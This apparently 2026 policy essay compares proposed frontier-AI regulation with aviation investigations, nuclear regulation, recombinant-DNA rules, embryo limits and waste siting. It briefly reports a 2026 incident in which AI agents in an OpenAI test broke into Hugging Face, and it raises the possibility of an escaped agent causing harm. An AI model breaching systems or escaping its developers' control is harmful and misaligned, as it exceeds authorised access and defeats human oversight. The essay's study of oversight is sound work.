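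### Investigating without blaming

Some dangers will get past every inspector and auditor, and other companies need to learn from them. Governments agreed on how to investigate air crashes in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. The sole purpose of an investigation under the annex is to prevent further accidents. Police and courts can still look for someone to punish, but in separate proceedings. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built it can send representatives, so the manufacturer's home government cannot quietly take over.

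The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation regulator. Congress made it fully independent in 1974, because its investigators sometimes have to criticise the regulator, as they did after the crash of TWA flight 514 that December. The board can demand documents and take possession of wreckage, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the department must say publicly whether it will follow them. American law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

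The US National Transportation Safety Board needs the manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft best, so it lets them help collect the facts. It keeps out lawyers and insurers, and writes the analysis itself. Companies that help may not publish their own account before the board does. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company released information about the driver and the car's driver-assistance system.

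The closest AI has come to such an investigation was after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each published a report in August 2026. METR covered the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, so it must have seen records that no customer would. This was considerably better than a company investigating itself, but neither outside group had a legal right to the evidence. OpenAI had run the test, held the agents' records and could decide what to hand over. It also had reasons to be careful, because anything it disclosed might help someone suing it. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* notes that the state's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the attack.

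The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would create something closer to the NTSB. Its National Cyber and AI Investigations Board would find the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent more. The board could not make or enforce rules, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. A majority of its members would have to vote for each investigation.

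The board would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and might itself have made mistakes before an attack. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to avoid this problem. Investigators whose jobs depend on the department they are investigating may also lose those jobs before they finish. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of its Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

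### What the laws and bills would allow

In 2023 OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. The idea then fell out of favour in Washington but has quickly returned. Hashim and colleagues consider three proposals in Congress serious attempts to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws.

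| Law or proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Who would check | Power to refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders to halt |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Senate bill | Private organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | House bill under revision | Private organisations that the government licenses | Suspend or restrict development if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
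| Illinois | Law; yearly audits start in 2028 | Independent auditors | The audit itself does not stop a release |
| European Union AI Act | Law; enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026 | European Commission, with outside experts if it chooses | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model; fines |
| Australia | Government has promised a law | A new regulator | Enforce rapid notification; further powers depend on the law |

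MONITOR and FRONTIER differ mainly in who has to prove what. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company could not release a model without approval, so doubt would delay the release. Under FRONTIER, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July, the government would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before it stepped in, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Doubt would therefore usually favour the company. The Cullen reforms moved the regulation of Britain's oil platforms towards MONITOR's approach, which puts the burden of proof on the company.

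The SAFE AI Act would set government safety standards and make developers liable for some unintended actions their models take against outsiders. It could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Rep. Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, that the act would include civil penalties and that states could add stronger protections. Trahan has moved FRONTIER closer to this position. The bill she and Obernolte introduced would have stopped states from adding certain duties of their own, but Lau, Frame and colleagues say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that her new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also add audits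 of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

Illinois's powers are modest by comparison. In *United States*, Tam describes the state's audits as yearly checks of compliance, so a company whose rules were too weak could still pass. The EU has greater powers. The Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself, but it does not approve models in advance. A recall would come only after release and could not undo damage that an agent had already done.

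A bill's definitions can also exclude the kind of accident that prompted it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a structured test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The SAFE AI draft is better suited to this kind of accident because it covers internal use.

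California may act before Congress does. In the autumn Governor Gavin Newsom recommended emergency shutdown powers, standing oversight by independent evaluators and a possible cap on the computing power a company can devote to AI-run research. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue these recommendations. Wiblin argues that companies could not easily escape such a law, because they cannot move all their researchers out of the state within months.

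### Will the regulator end up serving the industry?

Critics of regulation often point to capture, in which a regulator comes to protect the companies it oversees. The regulation of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant is a good example. Inspectors may hope for jobs in the industry, and they spend more time with its engineers than with the people an accident would harm. Regulators can also hand too much of their work to the companies, as American aviation officials did with Boeing.

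The bills in Congress would put the AI regulator in the Department of Commerce, which exists largely to promote American business. That would recreate part of the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974. The department is already under suspicion over its handling of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating one of Nvidia's customers for suspected smuggling, and that the case moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. Whether or not it did, an AI regulator would be safer as an independent commission.

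Private auditors have a different problem because the company they audit usually chooses and pays them, as it will under the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want other ways of paying auditors and a public body to supervise them. Capture would still be possible, but the alternative is to leave the decision with the company, which has a larger stake in it than any inspector hoping for a job there.

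### Can a regulator keep up?

British platforms had until November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted, more than seven years after Piper Alpha burned. AI models change much faster than oil platforms. Hashim and colleagues, who think SAFE AI is the best of the three bills, say its biggest problem is time. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would not for 18 months.

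The bills also have to become law. *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that FRONTIER went from a discussion draft to a bill in only seven weeks, but passing a bill is much harder. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and Wiblin thinks Congress does not yet have the votes to overcome a veto. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto on their own.

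Congress can limit delays by writing a deadline into the law, but it has to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* described a bill that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and let the company release the model if the government did not finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a similar proposal for tests by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under such a deadline, the strength of the review depends on the agency's budget, and a company with several models ready could submit them together and wait for the deadline to pass.

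If a model were refused whenever the regulator missed its deadline, the company would bear the cost of delay and have good reason to lobby for a better-staffed regulator. But an underfunded regulator could hold up harmless models for months. A sensible compromise would be to refuse by default only the models above a measured level of danger, and approve the rest by default.

### Who would know enough to refuse?

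Most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, and governments struggle to match their pay. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore prefers FRONTIER's system, under which the government would license private organisations to judge whether a developer's safety plan was adequate, and would intervene only in an emergency. Separate auditors would check that the developer was following the plan. Specialists would compete for the work and could revise their methods without waiting for a new law.

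Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the bill for National Security Agency reviews, replies that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. A private tester may not be allowed to know which details of a biological weapon a model should refuse to explain. The Institute for Security and Technology also questions whether it makes sense to build an industry of assessors for about five frontier developers when a government team might be quicker and more independent. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* presents both CAISI and private verifiers as strong options.

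Safety cases reduce how much a regulator has to know, because the developer does the analysis and the regulator looks for holes in it. The regulator does not have to be able to build the model, but does have to recognise an evasive answer. The number of resident evaluators also looks manageable, since two at each of five developers would be only ten people. However, the NRC's inspectors can call on hundreds of specialists when they see something they do not understand, and an AI regulator would have to hire specialists too.

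## The case for giving the public a part in the decision

A regulator's specialists can estimate how likely an accident is, but their training does not equip them to judge how much danger other people should accept, or for whose benefit. The case for letting the people exposed to a hazard help make that choice rests partly on rights and partly on a prediction that people who had no say will fight a project for decades, while people who could have refused it will mostly accept what they decided. Governments and industries have tried both approaches, so there is some evidence on the prediction.

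### Scientists agree among themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and multiply this recombinant DNA inside bacteria. They mostly used a laboratory strain of E. coli, a species that also lives in the human gut, and microbiologists worried that an altered strain might cause disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. They could not enforce the request, but laboratories largely complied.

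The pause lasted until a conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, counts 153 participants: 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg drew up the list from names that the organisers and the heads of three working groups suggested. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists. He could not come and proposed a younger member, whom they turned down because they wanted senior people.

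The organisers kept off the agenda the questions of whether anyone should do this research at all and how to keep it out of weapons. Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not there to raise the question of weapons.

Participants struggled to agree even on the narrower agenda. Some were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous in case the pause became permanent, and others expected governments to ban the work if scientists seemed careless. They settled the argument by ranking experiments and requiring stricter precautions for the riskier ones. Most work could resume, some of it only with bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH),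 the main American funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976.

The scientists had stopped work they wanted to do before it hurt anyone, which few industries have done. But the NIH's guidelines bound only the researchers it funded, and the people who lived near the laboratories had no part in writing them.

### The Cambridge review board

Harvard University was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at P3, the second-highest of the NIH's four levels of containment. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local paper. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the notice described a plan to "renovate" some space and did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. In June another local paper ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard", and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci,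 called public hearings.

Vellucci's voters in industrial East Cambridge had long watched other people decide where to put dangerous workplaces. He also enjoyed quarrelling with Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. He asked whether the experiments would be safer in an unpopulated part of the country. Science for the People complained in *Current Opinion* (1976) that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the two highest levels of containment. It later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

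The council also wanted a board to study the danger. In a City of Cambridge letter (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members. He picked nine residents, with the city's health commissioner as chair. They included a doctor, a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital, and Sheldon Krimsky, a policy researcher at Tufts University. Sullivan decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also decided against a panel of scientists, because scientists were the ones in dispute and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not taken sides. The board could hire consultants and ask the universities for safety reports and laboratory plans.

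Cambridge Day reports that the board's members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury. In December they agreed that the research should go ahead with extra safeguards. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who had opposed the laboratory, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had shown "sober judgement".

On 7 February 1977 the council turned the recommendations into law by nine votes to none. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that even Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required universities to follow the NIH guidelines, write safety manuals, test whether their organisms resisted common antibiotics, and try to detect whether experimental bacteria had reached their workers' intestines. A city committee would review projects and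 visit laboratories, and the health commissioner could close any that broke the rules. The ordinance banned experiments too dangerous for P3.

The board adopted most of the scientists' own precautions, so its decision was less of a rejection of Asilomar than people often suggest. Its members also raised questions that only residents were likely to ask. In 1980 a new company, Biogen, wanted to work with recombinant DNA in East Cambridge, and the board met again. It learned that many buildings near the site relied on wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which leaked into basements. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before releasing it.

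The rules annoyed some scientists. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) complained that the city had forbidden research the NIH allowed. But companies came to prefer them. Scheffler found internal papers in which a Biogen executive favoured Cambridge because the fight there was over, while neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. Another start-up, the Genetics Institute, tried nearby Somerville, which had no rules. One of its founders said he would be willing to swallow anything the company made, but the 200 residents who turned up were not convinced, and the city refused a permit. The company moved on to Boston, met more protests, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had their own regulations.

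This supports the prediction, though consent was not the only reason the peace lasted. Years had passed without an outbreak, and Cambridge needed jobs and tax revenue. Before a vote on the Genetics Institute's new site, Vellucci privately told the chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company there. The rules had also nearly disappeared. A 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 one, and by 1979 the city's committee had too few members to function. Biogen helped to revive the rules because it wanted to know what the city required of it.

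### Denmark makes it routine

Cambridge had to invent its procedure during a quarrel. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, created a standard one in the late 1980s. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces it to American conferences at which experts assessed medical technologies. The Danes gave the experts' place on the panel to ordinary citizens. A consensus conference runs as follows:

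1. Several months before parliament must deal with a technology, its members may ask the board for a conference. *Consensus Conferences* explains that the early start lets legislators have the citizens' views in time for the debate.
2. The board appoints a committee of experts and interested groups to oversee the process, and prepares background material.
3. It recruits a panel of 12 to 16 people, mixed in age, education and occupation, who have no professional stake in the subject.
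4. The panel spends two weekends learning about the technology. Members write the questions they want answered and help choose the experts who will answer them.
5. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the experts give their answers and the panel cross-examines them.
6. The panel withdraws to write its conclusions and reads them aloud to the experts, the audience and the press. Experts may correct factual mistakes but cannot change the conclusions.

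Panel members reach a consensus through discussion rather than by majority vote (Perko, 2025). A few determined people therefore cannot simply be outvoted, but the final wording may be vague where members disagree.

The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament then decided not to fund genetic work on animals under a research programme. The timing probably helped, because politicians received advice on a decision they were about to make. But they could still ignore the advice, and they could also withdraw their support for the board. In 2011 the Danish government ended the board's public funding, and the board carried on as a private foundation.

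### A limit that opponents could live with

The Cambridge board had to decide whether a danger was small enough. Embryo research raised a harder problem, because no safety precaution would satisfy someone who thought an embryo was a person. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first test-tube baby, the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead a committee on it. The committee's 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian, but only one embryologist, Anne McLaren. Ministers had picked these professionals, so the process was less public than Denmark's, although hundreds of people and organisations sent evidence.

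Warnock did not expect the members of her committee to agree on the moral status of embryos. She asked what law people could accept while still disagreeing. Most people seemed to want some limit that scientists could not cross, and McLaren suggested where to put it. About 15 days after fertilisation, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, from which the body begins to form. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so it is hard to regard it as one individual. In 1984 the committee proposed making it a crime to keep an embryo alive for research beyond 14 days. Warnock preferred a number of days to a test such as the ability to feel pain, because anyone could count the days.

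Three members opposed all embryo research, and four others objected to creating embryos for research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238–66 for a bill to ban embryo research, which failed only because it ran out of time. In 1990 Parliament made the 14-day limit law and created an authority to license the research. Opponents had not changed their minds, but they now had a fixed limit backed by the threat of prison, and researchers could plan years of work without fearing a ban.

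Warnock's committee had the advantage of setting a limit before anyone could break it. Nobody could keep a human embryo alive for anything like 14 days until 2016, when two teams reached 12 or 13. Pressure to relax the rule followed, and in 2024 the British licensing authority recommended extending the limit to 28 days.

### Burying nuclear waste

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries that have it plan to bury it. Finland, Sweden and Canada let the proposed communities refuse to host a burial site. The United States chose a site and overrode the objection of the state where it was located.

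| Site | Who could refuse | Votes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto, Finland | Eurajoki's municipal council | Council 20–7 in favour, January 2000; parliament 159–3, May 2001 | Construction licence 2015; operator applied to start disposal in December 2021 and began a trial run without real fuel in 2024 |
| Forsmark, Sweden | Östhammar's municipal council | Council 38–7 in favour, October 2020 | Government approval January 2022; construction began January 2025 |
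| Revell Lake, Canada | Township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation | Ignace residents 77 per cent in favour, 2024; the First Nation also voted to proceed, November 2024 | Site chosen November 2024; still needs regulatory approval, with opening planned for the 2040s |
| Yucca Mountain, United States | Nevada could object, but Congress could override it | House 306–117 and Senate 60–39 to override, 2002 | Licence application 2008; funding ended by 2011; never opened |

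Sweden's veto worked in practice. Residents of Storuman voted against hosting a repository in 1995, residents of Malå did the same in 1997, and the waste company left both. It later found two willing municipalities, Östhammar and Oskarshamn. The company and the reactor owners promised to invest in both, with the larger share going to the one that was not chosen, so a town could gain from taking part even if it wasn't selected.

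Congress treated Nevada differently. In 1982 it had promised to compare several sites, but in 1987 it dropped all of them except Yucca Mountain. Nevada fought the project in court and in Congress for the next two decades, and one of its senators, Harry Reid, eventually became majority leader and helped cut off the funding. The government had spent roughly $15 billion on the project. It has since paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect their waste.

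These cases fit the prediction well, but the veto was not the only difference between them. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, so many residents knew people who worked in the industry. Nevada had no nuclear power stations, but it had been the site of nuclear weapons tests. It is hard to tell how much of the result came from the veto and how much from familiarity and jobs.

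Canada also shows how difficult it can be to decide who the host is. In October 2024, only 51.2 per cent of voters in South Bruce, the other finalist, supported a repository. At Revell Lake, Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation said it had agreed to detailed studies but had not yet approved the repository. Eagle Lake First Nation, which also claims the area as its territory, went to court because the waste organisation had not recognised it as a host.

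### GM Nation

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An independent board held a six-week public debate called GM Nation?, with several hundred meetings around the country. About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and more than half said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The board also brought together 77 people with no special involvement in the subject for longer discussions. They started out less certain, but most grew more worried as they learned more.

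A separate team led by Tom Horlick-Jones of Cardiff University evaluated the debate. It found that people who came to the open meetings were unusually interested in GM crops and more hostile to them than the public as a whole. In the team's own survey, about 36 per cent opposed GM food and 13 per cent supported it, while many people were undecided. Most of the population had never heard of the debate. The team also thought the board had too little time and money. Even so, opponents easily outnumbered supporters in the survey, as they had at the meetings.

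The government had promised to listen but had not said how much weight it would give to what it heard. In March 2004 it acknowledged the unease, said it would judge each crop separately, and agreed in principle to one variety of GM maize, relying mainly on the results of farm trials. Bayer, the company behind the maize, withdrew it within weeks because of the conditions attached. Opponents got what they wanted, but they had learned from the debate that attending meetings did not decide the matter.

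### Asking the public about AI

Developers began experimenting with public input before most governments did. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a research model on the resulting principles. Participants had an unusually direct influence on that model, but they could not decide whether the company should build or release one.

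The panels of 2025 and 2026 have mostly examined how hospitals, employers and officials should use AI. In Ireland, a patients' organisation called IPPOSI assembled a jury of 24 people, chosen to reflect the population, which met between September and December 2024. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reported that the jury made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation to govern AI in healthcare. The jurors insisted that AI should always work alongside people. The government was not obliged to respond to their advice.

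Switzerland held a larger assembly, described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. Forty randomly selected residents of the country's French-speaking region produced 20 proposals, mainly on privacy, transparency and human control. The organisers also surveyed 734 people. The EPFL AI Center had started with 7,000 addresses that the national statistical office drew at random, balanced by age and sex. It offered the proposals to policymakers as a "compass", not tied to any particular decision.

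An assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, had a more definite audience, because its randomly selected members were advising the county on its own use of AI. They wanted staff training, regular reports, and a continuing say in fundamental decisions, according to *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, a report from Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for public participation. They presented their findings to the county council on 8 July 2026. The council runs the services in question, so it can adopt the advice on its own.

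Some events called assemblies differ from these. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh held what it called a stakeholder assembly, a one-day event with 99 participants, according to DDI's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The participants were people with an interest in the subject rather than a random sample. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reported that one of their main recommendations was for the British government to create a permanent assembly with randomly chosen members.

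None of these panels had a say in whether a frontier developer could train or release a model. Some campaigners want the public to have that power. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on a 2025 statement, with over 50,000 signatures, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was both "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it was safe. The statement did not specify whether a favourable poll would be enough to show buy-in.

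### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI developers did something similar to what Berg's group had done in 1974. They signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anybody's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing that progress. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that they wanted the option to slow down in case it became necessary. A few days later Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324.

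The signatories were influential but few. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early count in which they made up almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

Scientists had stopped when Berg and his colleagues asked them to, but the AI researchers carried on working. They said that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Biologists in 1974 were rivals too, but they competed mostly for discoveries and depended on a few public funders who could enforce a pause.

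The letter closely resembles Asilomar in another respect. Its signatories wrote that "society at large" might need more time, but proposed no way for society to take part in the decision. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, did say separately that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI, and that this would be impossible unless companies told the public more.

The letter's wording was a problem for the same reason. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI could destroy humanity, objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that ordinary readers would think of recent hacking incidents, whereas many signatories were worried about machines replacing people altogether. The blogger thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it as a way to collect more signatures. That may have been sensible for a petition, but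 people cannot consent to a danger that experts deliberately leave vague.

Most of what followed took place among executives and politicians. In September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws wrote a letter urging the companies to slow down together (New York State Assembly, 2026). Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of that month, reports that King Charles hosted AI company leaders at a private gathering in Scotland and that President Trump invited several of them to the White House. It also reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported a slowdown.

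### Whose consent would count?

Critics say public panels are unrepresentative. GM Nation's open meetings plainly were, and random selection only partly solves the problem, because people can decline the invitation. If the Swiss organisers sent their survey to all 7,000 addresses, only about one person in ten answered. Involve's *Consensus Conference* warns that a small panel may also leave out minorities. Organisers can pay people for their time and correct for age or education, but correcting for interest in the subject is harder. Still, a panel may not need to be a perfect sample. One official picked the Cambridge board's members by hand, and opponents still respected its work, apparently because the members had no stake in the outcome and spent months hearing both sides.

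A more serious objection is that most panels have no power, so politicians can praise a panel's report and then do what they already intended. Public bodies can fix this without handing over the final decision. The Cambridge board only advised, but the council had stopped the experiments until the board finished, so Harvard had a strong reason to co-operate. A government could similarly promise to answer each recommendation in public by a fixed date, before it licensed the activity. Without a commitment of this kind, organisers should probably tell participants that they are taking part in research rather than in the decision.

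AI also has no obvious host community. People near a data centre have to live with its noise and electricity demand, but an escaped agent could do its damage on another continent. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, made almost the same objection in 1976. He said an escaped organism would be a matter for the whole world, and asked why the discussion was only about Cambridge. The city regulated only the laboratories within its limits, and that was enough to change how they worked.

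California could do the same for AI, since so many of the researchers live there, but its voters would then be deciding for people in Nairobi or Manila who had no vote. The Living Library summarises proposals for a global citizens' assembly that could review AI summits and scientific reports, which would let more people speak but would not give them a veto. National governments have that power, but unlike a town deciding whether to accept nuclear waste, they have to worry that a rival will gain an advantage if they refuse. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because China would not.

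Public deliberation is slow as well. A Danish conference took months, and Finland's site needed almost two decades of study before parliament approved it. A citizens' panel could not decide within a week whether to halt a training run, but it could help decide in advance what should trigger a halt, as Warnock's committee did with its 14-day limit on embryo research. There may be less time to do this for AI. Embryologists accepted their limit more than thirty years before they could reach it, whereas the staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" thought their companies might already be close to automating AI research.

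## The case that culture cannot prevent the worst accidents

Speaking up, reporting a near miss or refusing a licence prevents an accident only if someone works out what is going wrong in time to act. Charles Perrow doubted that this was always possible. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, and came to believe that accidents of that kind were inherent in the design of the plant. Better managers and training might make them rarer, but he did not think anyone could rule them out.

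### Complexity and coupling

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, Perrow sorted systems by two properties. One is interactive complexity, where a failure in one part can affect a seemingly unrelated part. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from a late stage of production to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the late stage can disrupt the earlier one. On an assembly line, by contrast, staff can easily see how a stopped machine will affect the next one.

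The other property is tight coupling, which means that the system has little slack. Steps follow quickly in a fixed order, and nobody can pause the process or improvise a substitute. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can teach the class of a lecturer who is ill. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If the wall gives way nobody can stop the water, but everybody understands what is happening. Perrow placed some familiar systems like this:

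| | Predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, nuclear weapons |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research companies |

A normal accident needs both complexity and tight coupling. Two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw, and the damage spreads before the operators understand it. Such accidents may be very rare, and "normal" means only that the possibility is built into the system. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that extra warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident because they add complexity. The Chernobyl crew, for example, were testing a safety feature when their reactor exploded.

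These systems also seem to need two incompatible kinds of management. Failures spread so quickly that staff need central orders, but perhaps only the operators beside the machinery can make sense of an unexpected combination of faults. Perrow saw no clear solution short of massive redesign. Where one accident could kill hundreds, he thought society should make the system simpler and slower, shrink it drastically or give it up.

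### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

The accident Perrow uses as his main example began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. The control room had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The crew relied instead on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit.

| Time | In the plant | In the control room |
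|---|---|---|
| 4.00 am | Pumps supplying the steam generators stopped, and the turbine and reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open. | A light showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off. The crew assumed that the valve had closed. |
| 4.02 | Emergency pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute to the cooling circuit. | The level in the pressuriser kept rising. |
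| 4.05 | Water in the circuit was about to boil. | An operator turned off one emergency pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute. |
| 4.08 | Backup water reached the steam generators for the first time. | An operator found and opened two valves that somebody had left closed. A maintenance tag had covered one of the warning lights. |
| 4.11 | Escaped coolant was collecting at the bottom of the containment building. | An alarm sounded, but the crew did not know where the water came from. |
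| 5.14–5.41 | The main coolant pumps shook because steam was passing through them. | The crew turned them off to prevent damage. |
| 6.22 | The leak stopped, with the top of the core already out of the water. | The crew closed a second valve behind the one that had stuck. |
| 7.20 | Emergency water flowed at full rate again, for 18 minutes. | Radiation alarms were sounding, and four minutes later the station manager declared a general emergency. |

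The crew cut the emergency water because they had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, which would make the pressure hard to control and might damage the plant. A high level in the pressuriser normally meant there was plenty of water throughout the cooling system. That morning, steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge reading rose while the core was running dry. About a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

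Over half the core melted, but very little radiation escaped. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average extra dose to the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), called the accident unpreventable. The valve that failed had failed once before, and the company had then fitted an indicator light. The light was misleading because it showed only what signal the valve had received, not whether it had closed. The hot pipe beyond the valve should have suggested a leak, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the pipe was usually hot. Perrow thought that most "operator error" in such accidents counts as error only once investigators know what went wrong.

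The warning from Davis-Besse is harder to fit into this account. In 1977, operators there made the same mistake with the reactor at only 9 per cent of full power. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, then wrote a memo asking the company to tell every customer not to cut the emergency water too soon. The memo went to the customer service side of the company and stayed there for months. When a colleague eventually asked about it at the water cooler, the answer was too vague for him to tell whether it referred to the engineers' concern or a different one. The company did not send the warning until after the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the accident found that the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded several earlier warnings.

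Perrow replied that utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and that it was clear only in hindsight which ones mattered. He added that the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant within months, and that experts partly reversed them. These are good reasons not to expect warnings to prevent every accident. They are less convincing for this accident, because the engineers had identified the exact mistake and asked for a specific instruction.

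Perrow's forecast has also held up poorly. In 1981 he expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American plants in the next five years. "Near accident" is a loose category, but no American power reactor has melted down since.

### Bombers, bears and backups

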